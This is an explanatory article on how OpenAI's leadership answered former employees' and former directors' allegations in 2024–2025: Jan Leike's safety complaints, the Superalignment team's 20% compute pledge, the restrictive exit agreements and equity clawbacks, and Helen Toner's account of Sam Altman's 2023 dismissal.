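# How OpenAI's leaders answered former insiders' safety allegations, 2024–2025

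## The May 2024 resignations and the first replies

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as smart as a person, and believed a nonprofit would do so more safely than a business. In 2024 and 2025, several former employees and two former board members said publicly that the company had drifted from that aim. They accused it of neglecting safety and silencing people who left, and said its chief executive, Sam Altman, had misled the board. Altman and his colleagues answered some of these allegations at length, others in a line or two, and others not at all.

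Directors are among the critics because of how OpenAI governs itself. Large AI models are expensive to build, and Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* recounts that the company reorganised to raise tens of billions of dollars. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge of the new for-profit arm and could dismiss the chief executive. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, though *OpenAI Report Card* complains that nearly the same people sit on both boards.

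In November 2023 the board used its power. It dismissed Altman because, in the words that Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, quotes, he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. Hundreds of employees threatened to quit unless Altman came back, as Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, describes, and within days he did. Ilya Sutskever, the cofounder and chief scientist who had voted for the dismissal and given Altman the news, said he regretted his part in it and lost his board seat. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley left the board too. Both had been directors, not employees: they oversaw Altman and never worked for him. (Toner later gave a fuller account of the dismissal, against which the new board set the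 WilmerHale review, a law firm's inquiry that it had commissioned.)

After Altman's return, the people who spoke for OpenAI were mostly Altman, Brockman, new board chair Bret Taylor, new board member and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and chief strategy officer Jason Kwon. Spokespeople made many of the other statements.

### Leike's thread

In July 2023 OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, who headed the company's work on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. Both men resigned in mid-May 2024. Sutskever left politely, writing that he trusted the company to build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

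In a thread on X on 17 May, Leike wrote that OpenAI's safety culture and processes had for years "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for a long time, until they reached a breaking point.

His second complaint was that his own team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months. Leike said, without giving figures, that it had sometimes struggled for compute, the processing power used for AI research, and that its work had become harder and harder to do.

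The third charge, the most serious, was about future models, so a company could be open to it even if it treated its current products with care. Leike thought that OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, and he listed security, monitoring, robustness against attack and societal impact alongside alignment. He wrote that these problems are hard and that "I am concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there."

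### The reply of 18 May

Altman answered first with a short post, which Fortune (2024) reported. He thanked Leike, promised a longer post, and wrote, "he's right we have a lot more to do". Neither he nor Brockman made a plainer concession in the days that followed, although Altman did not specify what remained to be done.

Brockman published *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims* on 18 May in his and Sam Altman's names. They thanked Leike, then wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks, called for international governance of AGI before such calls were popular, and helped found the science of testing AI systems for catastrophic risk. They said its staff had worked hard to release GPT-4 safely, and they cited its Preparedness Framework, a policy adopted in 2023 and meant to make safety work keep pace with each new model. They wrote that they did not yet know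 when future systems that act on users' behalf would be safe enough to release, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

That last remark and the account of GPT-4 are their answer to the charge about shiny products. The answer is loose, because they named no product that OpenAI had held back and set no test that would oblige it to hold one back. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported a later case of the company giving up speed, when it paused some training of its most advanced models in August 2026. That was a pause in training, two years later and under different pressures, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI weighed products against safety in 2024.

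The two men agreed that "the future is going to be harder than the past" and that safely delivering more capable systems would take an enormous amount of foundational work. They did not say whether OpenAI was on course to do that work in time, which Leike doubted.

Their post did not address the complaint about compute or even use the word. It also did not name the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had just disbanded. They did not address the long disagreement over priorities either, unless a line about "harmony of safety and capabilities" counts.

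### A new committee, and Geneva

Ten days later, on 28 May, OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise the full board on critical safety decisions, with 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Its members were four directors, Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, and some of OpenAI's staff. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, pointed out that Leike had just accused the leadership of neglecting safety, and Altman, who headed that leadership, would now help review it. In September Altman gave up his seat. Zico Kolter took the chair, and the committee gained the power to delay launches, according to Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*. The September version answers Leike's complaint about safety processes much better than the May one did, since a committee without the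 chief executive could now delay a release.

On 30 May, between those two versions, Altman appeared by video at a United Nations conference in Geneva. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, reminded him that Sutskever and Leike had left OpenAI. Thompson said that everyone in the room was on Altman's aeroplane, and asked him to convince them that the wing would not fall off.

Altman told him to "look at our actions and the models that we've released". He said that when OpenAI was working on GPT-3, people had doubted that anyone could make such systems safe, and that a few years later the company had released something that met a high standard. He credited many teams working on alignment research, safety systems and monitoring, and mentioned OpenAI's recent work against covert influence operations. He also thought moving the Superalignment researchers closer to other research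 teams would be "a very positive development".

Those quotations come from a software-generated transcript, Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), which contains some errors. For example, it has Altman saying that OpenAI learns from "content of reality", where he almost certainly said "contact with reality". SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Altman Sidesteps Questions About Governance, Johansson at UN AI Summit* quotes other answers from the same interview and matches the transcript almost word for word, but it does not quote the answer about the departures. The meaning of that answer is clear enough, but its exact wording depends on the software transcript.

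This is an incomplete reply to Leike, who had complained about how OpenAI divided its compute and how ready it was for systems it had not yet built. Outsiders could examine the released models, but not either of those things. They got a closer view only in November 2026, when OpenAI began letting four organisations, including the AI evaluators METR and Apollo Research, examine its models' alignment and its safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangement.

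### The 20% pledge

The complaint about compute followed a public promise from OpenAI. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which Leike and Sutskever wrote, the company said it was starting the new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". The plan needed a lot of compute because the team meant to build an AI system roughly as good as a human at alignment research, test whether it was trustworthy, and then run it on a huge scale to solve the rest of the problem.

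Readers at the time thought the compute belonged to the team. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, told its newsletter subscribers that the team came "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute".

Four days after Leike's thread, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to that share, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity in between. The sources said OpenAI routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who decided on them. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after Altman's dismissal and return, when the team lost Sutskever's influence. One disagreed and said the shortage had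 existed from the start.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, or losing vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned) under the exit agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. Still, six people agreed on the main point, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In September 2024, former employee William Saunders said something similar under his own name, telling the Senate that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed" (Saunders, 2024).

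It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke its promise than whether the team got too little compute. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever explained how to count the 20%. It could mean 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 and still have kept its promise, since the four years run until July 2027. That schedule would have been odd for a team that aimed to solve the problem within those four years, and OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months.

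In July 2024 the question reached Washington. Five members of the U.S. Senate wrote to Altman asking whether OpenAI would honour its commitment and, if it would not, what percentage it was really spending. Kwon replied on 31 July that the company was upholding the pledge, as NDTV reported, and his letter added that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company and not one team. Altman posted the next day. "As we said last July", he wrote, OpenAI was committed to giving safety work throughout the company "at least 20% of the computing resources", a sentence that Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduces. What OpenAI had said the previous July was different:

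| Statement | 20% of what | For what | Over what time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 5 July 2023 | "the compute we've secured to date" | "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" | four years |
| Kwon's letter, 31 July 2024 | the compute secured by July 2023 | AI safety, across the company | several years |
| Altman's post, 1 August 2024 | "the computing resources" | "safety efforts across the entire company" | none given |

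The original 2023 announcement partly supports Kwon and Altman. In it, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" and said that it expected "many teams to contribute", so the compute was never strictly the team's alone. But the compute was for one problem, controlling AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI described the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work. Under the 2024 wording, compute used to catch abuse of ChatGPT could count towards the 20%, which makes the promise easier to keep.

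Altman's version is more generous in another respect. The original pledge was a fifth of the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that shrinks as a share of the total whenever the company buys more. Altman's version gave no date, so a fifth of "the computing resources" would grow with the total. He probably did not mean to enlarge the pledge, since he presented himself as repeating it. He gave no figure for what OpenAI had spent under either reading. The senators had also asked about "research on AI safety" in general, so his general answer met their question as worded.

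### One team or many

The argument over compute reflects a disagreement about how a company should organise safety work, and OpenAI's side is stronger than its short replies to Leike suggest. Altman made the case best in Geneva, when Thompson asked about a proposal that AI companies spend a million dollars on safety for every million they spend on making their models more powerful. Altman said he did not know what that would mean. People want a model to do their task without doing harm, he argued, and much of the engineering serves both aims. He compared this to an airliner, whose passengers want to arrive without crashing. Some of the design work clearly serves one aim or the other, but most of it goes into a single system that has to achieve both.

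If that is right, a count of the people or chips in one safety team measures very little of the company's safety work. OpenAI lists among its safety practices the enforcement of usage policies, tests by hired attackers, limits on access to sensitive algorithms, and work with governments, and no single team could do all of that. Many dozens of employees were still working on safety after the resignations, according to Goldman. The methods of a separate team for the far future also protect no one until the people who train the models adopt them, so moving the team's researchers closer to those people could help. OpenAI also had results to show. Inquirer's *OpenAI says AI is 'safe enough' as scandals raise concerns* reported that Altman called GPT-4 "far from perfect" that same month, but he could fairly say that people generally considered it safe enough for a wide variety of uses.

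Leike's reason for finding this insufficient appears in the 2023 announcement he wrote with Sutskever. OpenAI trains its models to behave well partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The method works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. They can't do this with a system much smarter than they are, so Leike and Sutskever wrote that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". The record that Altman and Brockman pointed to comes entirely from models whose answers people can check, such as GPT-4, so it is weak evidence about how models will behave when people can no longer check their answers.

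The two sides were closer on method than they appeared. Leike and Sutskever had planned to study the problem on existing models, and Altman and Brockman named one of the Superalignment team's own topics, "scalable oversight" (using AI to help people supervise AI), as a hard problem still to solve. They disagreed about how many resources to devote to this work before any product needed it. Altman did not address a weakness of spreading the work across teams. Product teams hear every day about the faults users run into, but no user can yet report the failure of a superintelligence. Work of that kind needs someone with the standing to claim resources for it, and according to Kahn's sources, the Superalignment team had lost the only such person it had.

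More people who might have continued the work on other teams left that summer, including the cofounder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had gone. If this one critic's estimate is roughly right, OpenAI was losing many of the people who knew how to do the work while it was spreading that work across the company.

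## Altman's apology for the equity clause

On 17 May 2024, the day Leike posted his thread about resigning, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported one reason so few former OpenAI employees had criticised the company. She had seen its exit agreement. According to her report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even admitting it existed would violate it. People who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity.

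Altman apologised the next day and conceded more than he and Brockman did in their reply to Leike. He also said he had not known about the threat to people's equity. At least one former employee later called that claim a lie.

### How the exit agreement worked

OpenAI is a private company, so its staff cannot sell their equity on a stock exchange. They hold units in Aestas, a company that exists to hold OpenAI equity. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a quarter of a grant vests on the first anniversary and the rest vests in equal monthly instalments over the next three years. Equity often makes up most of what an OpenAI employee expects to earn, and employees tend to regard vested equity as theirs for good.

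When an employee resigned, their remaining equity units stopped vesting, which is normal, and OpenAI sent them a letter about the units that had already vested. In one such letter, OpenAI (2024) told a departing employee that, to keep those units, "you are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days".

A release of claims is a promise not to sue over anything that has happened so far. Many companies ask for one and offer severance pay in return. OpenAI's form offered no new money, and employees who signed it only got to keep the units that had already vested.

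The form also went well beyond legal claims. Its non-disparagement clause, which had no end date, barred the employee from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to anyone in a way meant to harm OpenAI's reputation. There were exceptions for rights that people cannot legally sign away. The employee also promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever", except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family. If OpenAI could show a breach, it could take back the equity, so someone who signed and kept their units could still lose them by criticising the company five years later.

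Someone who left and refused to sign a release faced a clawback, in which the company cancels or takes back vested equity. Under section 7.5(c) of the Aestas agreement, if they did not sign within 60 days, their units "shall be cancelled and reduced to zero (0)". Under that wording, the cancellation would happen without anyone at OpenAI deciding on it.

However, Section 7.5(c) requires only "a general release of claims" and does not mention criticism. OpenAI put the non-disparagement clause in the form it sent employees when they left, which was when they had the most to lose by refusing. The form also expired after seven days, although the letter allowed 60.

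### What a ban on selling costs

OpenAI could also pressure people without cancelling their equity. Piper's second report, which Vox published on 22 May, describes a former employee who declined to sign and found a lawyer. The company stopped warning him that it could cancel his units, but told him in new papers that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. Tender offers are organised sales that let holders of a private company's equity turn it into cash.

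Suppose an engineer, Maria, leaves with vested units worth $3 million at the latest tender price. In at least two tender offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million each and current employees up to $10 million, according to a CNBC article that Newsio (2024) reposted. If Maria signs and the same limit applies, she can sell $2 million in the next offer and the other $1 million in the one after. If she refuses and OpenAI cancels her units, she gets nothing.

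If Maria refuses and OpenAI bars her from tender offers, she still owns $3 million on paper but has no way to turn it into money. She cannot sell to a private buyer, because the Aestas agreement forbids transfers without the company's consent. She could wait for a share of the profits, but OpenAI warns on the agreement's first page that it "may never make a profit". Her best hope is that OpenAI goes public, because the threatened ban covered only sales it arranged "as a private company". That possibility makes the ban slightly less bad than a clawback, but while OpenAI stays private, she cannot spend any of the $3 million in either case. As Piper pointed out, OpenAI could do this to someone and still truthfully say that it had clawed nothing back.

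### The post of 18 May

Altman wrote in his post that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, that it never would from people who refused to sign, that the provision should not have existed, and that he had not known what was happening. Readers can check all four claims against Piper's report of 22 May, for which she obtained hundreds of pages of company documents.

No published evidence contradicts Altman's statement that "we have never clawed back anyone's vested equity". Piper found that OpenAI had threatened to cancel units, but she reported no case in which it had done so. The company also told her it had not taken equity away "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". If so, some people refused to sign and kept their units, and OpenAI did not apply its automatic cancellation rule to them.

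That is a point in the company's favour, but it does not show that the clause was harmless. Most departing employees gave in, according to Piper, so OpenAI would rarely have needed to carry out the threat. When one employee asked for two more weeks to review the papers, an OpenAI representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". Another asked for one more week, but a representative insisted on the seven-day deadline.

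Altman wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", but his promise about the future only ruled out clawing it back from people who did not sign a separation agreement or a non-disparagement agreement. He did not mention tender offers, in which OpenAI had absolute discretion over who could sell, or OpenAI's power to reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero. Piper found both powers in the papers.

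Piper asked whether OpenAI had used, or planned to use, tender offers against former employees. A spokesperson told her that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. This did not answer her question, because an equal price does not help someone who cannot sell at all. It also omitted that earlier tender offers had penalised former employees who joined competitors, as Fortune (2024) later reported.

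Altman conceded the most about the provision itself, writing that it "should never have been something we had in any documents or communication". He did not defend it as normal practice, which would have been difficult. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Altman played down how far the provision reached. He described it as "potential equity cancellation" in "our previous exit docs", but it was also in the papers that set up the company holding the equity, where cancellation was automatic. The provision was also recent. In a message leaked to Vox, Kwon told staff that it dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it only about a month earlier. The representative who insisted on seven days did so that same spring.

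### A signature and what it proves

Altman wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Piper's documents cast the most doubt on this claim. On 10 April 2023, as OpenAI's chief executive, he had signed the holding company's incorporation documents, which included the 60-day rule. When Piper checked the signature page to see who had set all this up, all three signatures were Altman's.

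She asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got there without Altman's knowledge, and whether his signature contradicted his post. The company did not directly answer either question. Spokesperson Tanya Takahashi told IT Brew that Altman's post was the company's full statement on the matter (*Sam Altman ‘genuinely embarrassed’ by OpenAI’s ultra-restrictive NDAs*, 2024).

Altman's signature shows that he could have known what he was agreeing to, but not that he read it. In the most charitable account, lawyers drafted a long agreement, mostly about tax, transfers and profits, and a busy chief executive signed it where they told him to. The clause is about 50 pages in, under a heading about vesting. Even an attentive reader would have found only a release of claims there, and might have thought it routine. Employees had accepted the same condition in their own grant agreements, and some of them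 noticed it only much later, even though their own money was at stake. On this account, "this" in Altman's sentence means the threats to people who were leaving, which he could have missed even if he had once read the clause, though he did say that he should have known.

Critics can answer most of this. Equity was the main way OpenAI paid people, so a rule that could wipe it out was important. The papers contained several such powers, and Benton-Hayes's opinion suggests that a lawyer would not have put them in as boilerplate. A chief executive might be expected to ask for them, or at least to hear about them. Piper found it hard to see how the executives could have signed both the incorporation papers and the exit letters without realising what was going on.

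The critics have the stronger argument that Altman should have known about the equity clause, but he had already conceded that. The signature makes his denial that he did know less likely to be true, but does not refute it. Drafts, emails or testimony from the lawyers involved could settle the question, but none of that is public. The signature is even weaker evidence that he knew about the non-disparagement clause, because section 7.5(c) does not contain one.

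Kwon's position is harder to defend. His name, as general counsel, is on the two-page exit letter, which states the condition in one plain sentence. He may have let staff send out a template over his name, but he was the company's senior lawyer, and the letter's whole purpose was to tell people what would happen when they left. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release containing the non-disparagement clause.

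### What OpenAI changed

Kwon took responsibility, writing to staff, "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me". He told Piper that the company was sorry for the distress it had caused people who had worked hard for it. He did not explain how the provision had got into the papers in 2019 or who had wanted it there.

On 22 May OpenAI announced that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers. It said it would release former employees from clauses they had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", and notify them. In the memo that followed, OpenAI promised not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the papers. Several former employees said publicly that they had received the memo.

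The exception covers agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. The standard form contains no such promise, so people who signed only that form are free to criticise the company. A mutual promise suggests that someone negotiated their own terms, which senior people are better placed to do. OpenAI had a fair reason to treat these cases separately, since the employee may want to keep that protection. But it did not say how many people have such agreements. Outsiders cannot tell whether a senior former executive who has never criticised the company is barred from doing so.

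The release allows amendments only in a document that both parties sign. A memo from OpenAI alone is therefore better understood as a promise not to enforce the clause than as a new contract. Breaking such a public promise would be awkward for the company, but a nervous former employee might still have wanted a version signed by both parties.

OpenAI kept its power over tender offers for another month. In June it told staff that current and former employees could now take part equally in its annual tender offers. It also dropped a provision that some feared would let it force anyone to sell back their shares at "fair market value" and at its "sole and absolute discretion" (CNBC article reposted by Newsio, 2024). When OpenAI held a tender offer that December, with Japan's SoftBank as the buyer, Fortune noted that even Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left to start Anthropic,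 one of OpenAI's main rivals, might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they owned.

Within about five weeks of Piper's first report, OpenAI had dealt with most of what she found. In his post of 18 May, Altman had promised not to cancel people's units, said the team was already fixing the standard exit papers, and invited any former employee worried about an old agreement to contact him to have it fixed. The changes OpenAI made in May and June went further. It released former employees without waiting for them to ask and opened the tender offers to them.

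### The SEC complaint and the senators

In July the dispute shifted from equity to whistleblower law. OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, and on 1 July they wrote to its chair, Gary Gensler. They alleged that the company used "illegally restrictive non-disclosure agreements" (quoted in Grassley, 2024). When The Washington Post reported the complaint on 13 July, OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure papers.

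The exit form offers some support to each side. OpenAI expressly allowed former employees to file charges with any state or federal agency and to give it information, so someone who had signed could still go to the SEC. But they also had to give up any money due to them if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties that their information leads to, and a waiver that covered those payments would remove a strong reason to come forward. It is unclear whether this one did, because one paragraph waives recovery of any kind and another waives only recovery "from OpenAI", which would not include a payment from the SEC. The complaint also concerned agreements that current employees had signed, so the exit form is evidence on only part of it.

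Charles Grassley, a Republican senator who had campaigned against restrictive secrecy agreements for more than a decade, wrote to Altman on 1 August and gave him two weeks to reply. Grassley's staff had already spoken to OpenAI's staff twice and asked for records. In the letter, he asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements and requested copies of the new versions. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced.

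OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to Grassley. It had, however, just answered a similar question from the five senators who asked about the 20% pledge. Their U.S. Senate letter had asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. Kwon confirmed this on 31 July, again with an exception for mutual agreements, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*. Altman repeated in his post of 1 August that the company had voided the terms in May. These statements answer Grassley's first question, though without the copies he wanted, but do not address his other two, about requests to talk to the authorities and about SEC investigations.

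The five senators had also asked OpenAI to commit to removing any other provision that could punish employees for speaking out, such as the power to keep people out of tender offers. Kwon answered that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. This was odd, because the senators had not asked about cancellation, and the company had a better answer in the rules it had changed in June.

### Markov's declaration and the 2026 trial

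The question of what Altman knew came up again in April 2025, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a cofounder of OpenAI, had brought against the company and Altman, accusing them of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Twelve former employees asked the judge to hear their views, and one of them, the researcher Todor Markov, attached his own declaration. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying directly to staff about his knowledge of the non-disparagement agreements and the extent of his involvement in them.

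Markov was describing an all-staff meeting in 2024. According to Futurism, Altman told employees there that he had known nothing of the clause, and Vox published the papers with his signature soon afterwards. Markov's account is therefore evidence that Altman made the denial to his own staff, who had more at stake than the public, as well as on X. To show that the denial was false, the published accounts of Markov's declaration rely on the same signature that Piper found, and they mention no conversation or email in which Altman discussed the clause. By then Markov worked at Anthropic, but he also had much of his life's savings in OpenAI equity.

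OpenAI did not comment directly on Markov's accusation that Altman had lied. It responded to the twelve former employees' case about the nonprofit, saying that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that some of them now worked at Anthropic, which has the same corporate structure that OpenAI was planning to adopt.

Musk's case went to trial in the spring of 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported Altman's testimony on 12 May. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him, "Are you completely trustworthy?" According to Tech Brew, Molo then brought up earlier testimony from insiders who had called Altman untruthful, including Mira Murati and Tasha McCauley, and suggested that Altman had misled the Senate in 2023 about whether he had a stake in OpenAI. None of this concerned the exit agreement, although the trial was a chance to question Altman about the clause in court. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported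 that the jury took less than two hours to find for OpenAI and Altman, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on what Altman knew when he signed the Aestas papers.

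## The board's defence of Altman against Toner and McCauley

In May 2024 Altman said that he had not known about the equity clause. Ten days later Helen Toner, a former director who had joined OpenAI's board in 2021, discussed his 2023 dismissal on the podcast *The TED AI Show* and explained why she and three colleagues had stopped taking his word. In the same week, she and Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018, published an article in *The Economist* arguing that AI companies must not govern themselves.

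Leike had complained about OpenAI's priorities, but Toner and McCauley accused Altman of keeping the board from finding out what was going on.

### The allegations

Toner said Altman had for years made the directors' job very difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). Her best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she said the board learned about on Twitter.

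Toner also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. She said he had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies. (OpenAI had said earlier that year that it put the fund in his name because that was quick, and that he had no financial interest in it.) In October 2023, she said, after she co-wrote a paper that rated Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's, Altman began lying to other directors to push her off the board. By her account, the directors were already discussing whether to dismiss him.

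Toner did not claim that any one of these episodes justified the dismissal. She said that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation, and that the four directors decided only after years of this that they could not believe him. She also rejected the rumour that a technical breakthrough had frightened them into acting.

In *The Economist*, Toner and McCauley wrote of "a toxic culture of lying" and psychologically abusive behaviour. They concluded that if any company could have governed itself while developing AI safely, it would have been OpenAI, and that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

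### The reply of 30 May

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers rejected these claims in the same magazine, as Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) reports. They cited the WilmerHale review, which had examined 30,000 documents, interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and concluded that neither concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products nor the speed of its work had led to Altman's dismissal. Taylor and Summers also said that in six months of working with Altman, they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues and consistently collegial with his management team".

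They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This explains why the launch might have seemed too minor to bring to the board, but it does not contradict Toner's claim that the board learned of it from Twitter.

They also pointed to the new safety committee and OpenAI's voluntary commitments to the White House. They treated the matter as closed after WilmerHale's inquiry and did not propose another.

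### What WilmerHale found

OpenAI (2023) announced on 8 December that a committee of two directors, Taylor and Summers, had interviewed several law firms and chosen two lawyers from WilmerHale. Taylor and Summers had therefore commissioned the review they cited in *The Economist* and received its findings. Neither had served on the board in the years Toner described, so they had no conduct of their own to defend. But they had joined the board to end a crisis, and a finding that Altman was a liar would have restarted it.

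In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary and returned Altman to the board. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that:

- a loss of trust between the old board and Altman led to the dismissal;
- the old board's public statement "accurately recounted" its decision and its reasons;
- product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances and its statements to investors, customers or business partners were not the cause;
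- the directors acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns;
- they had the discretion to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Taylor and Summers relied on the third finding, which concerns the directors' motives, while Toner's allegation concerns Altman's honesty. Even if safety played no part in the directors' decision to dismiss him, that would not show whether he had been honest with them.

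The second finding is more relevant, because it refers to the statement accusing Altman of not being "consistently candid". But it is also about motives. WilmerHale accepted that the directors had given their real reason, which doesn't make the reason correct. Taylor was generous to the directors on this point, telling reporters that the review had "concluded the board acted in good faith" (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024).

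The last finding does not show whether the board had strong reasons to dismiss Altman or whether he misled its directors. A board with broad discretion can dismiss a chief executive for weak reasons, and it may have no duty to remove one who has misled it to some degree.

WilmerHale's lawyers had heard the charge of dishonesty. When the review ended, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight" should be unacceptable, according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). Yet OpenAI's summary contains no finding on whether Altman lied. The lawyers may not have reached one, or OpenAI may have left it out. Outsiders cannot check, because the company published only the summary. In April 2026 Tech Brew relayed a finding by *The New Yorker* that the investigation had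 not produced a written report. If so, outsiders would have to rely on the people WilmerHale briefed to learn what it found.

### Critics and defenders

In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Gary Marcus accused Taylor and Summers of attacking a straw man. He argued that the old board had said Altman was not candid, and had never claimed that an immediate danger prompted the dismissal. He noted that Taylor and Summers never used the word "candor" and mentioned trustworthiness only when writing about software.

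Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, is right about the main omission but judges the rest too harshly. Toner and McCauley had criticised OpenAI's safety practices as well as Altman, and one of Toner's examples was about safety processes. Many people in 2024 also believed that the board had acted because of some alarming discovery, so Taylor and Summers had reason to correct that, though Toner had just done so herself.

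The directors' only direct answer on honesty was that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". This is weak evidence about the years before they arrived. They had watched him for six months, just after the previous board had dismissed him for lack of candour, when he had good reason to be careful. Directors also cannot easily tell what a chief executive has left out unless they later learn it from someone else.

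A better argument for Altman is that his accusers had published so little. The old board gave the public one vague phrase in November 2023. Six months later Toner gave a few examples from memory, said she could not share all of them, and produced no documents. She named no rule requiring Altman to tell the board about a product launch. WilmerHale, which had far more material than any outsider, had faulted the directors for acting without a full inquiry. After the review, the new board said it had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. Its members included Adam D'Angelo, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman and the only one of them to keep his seat.

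D'Angelo's support is probably the most telling of these points, because he had heard the original complaints and then WilmerHale's findings. Still, he could have believed both that Altman had misled the board and that OpenAI was better off keeping him. Murati and Sutskever later described similar views in court.

### Altman's answer in Geneva

On the day Taylor and Summers replied, Nicholas Thompson asked Altman in their Geneva interview whether the board had learned of ChatGPT from Twitter. Altman said that he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection. He said that she "genuinely cares about a good AGI outcome" but declined to go through her claims line by line.

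Altman's one factual point was that OpenAI had "talked a lot with our board about a release plan", although it had regarded ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview" and had not expected its success. It is unclear whether this was a denial, though it sounds like one. In Digital Watch's transcript, Altman went on to say that GPT-3.5 was already available, that OpenAI had long since finished training GPT-4, and that it was working out a gradual release of that model. If the plan he had discussed with the board was for GPT-4, he and Toner could both be telling the truth, because the directors could have known that something was coming and still read about ChatGPT on Twitter.

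Thompson asked whether Altman wanted to leave it there. "I think so," Altman said. He had not answered the yes-or-no question of whether anyone told the board about ChatGPT before the launch, and he did not address the former director's other examples. Still, a chief executive may sensibly avoid arguing with her in front of a conference audience.

### Testimony under oath

Musk's lawsuit revived the subject in May 2026. His lawyers tried to show that Altman could not be trusted with OpenAI's mission by questioning the people who had worked most closely with him. The jury saw much of this testimony on video.

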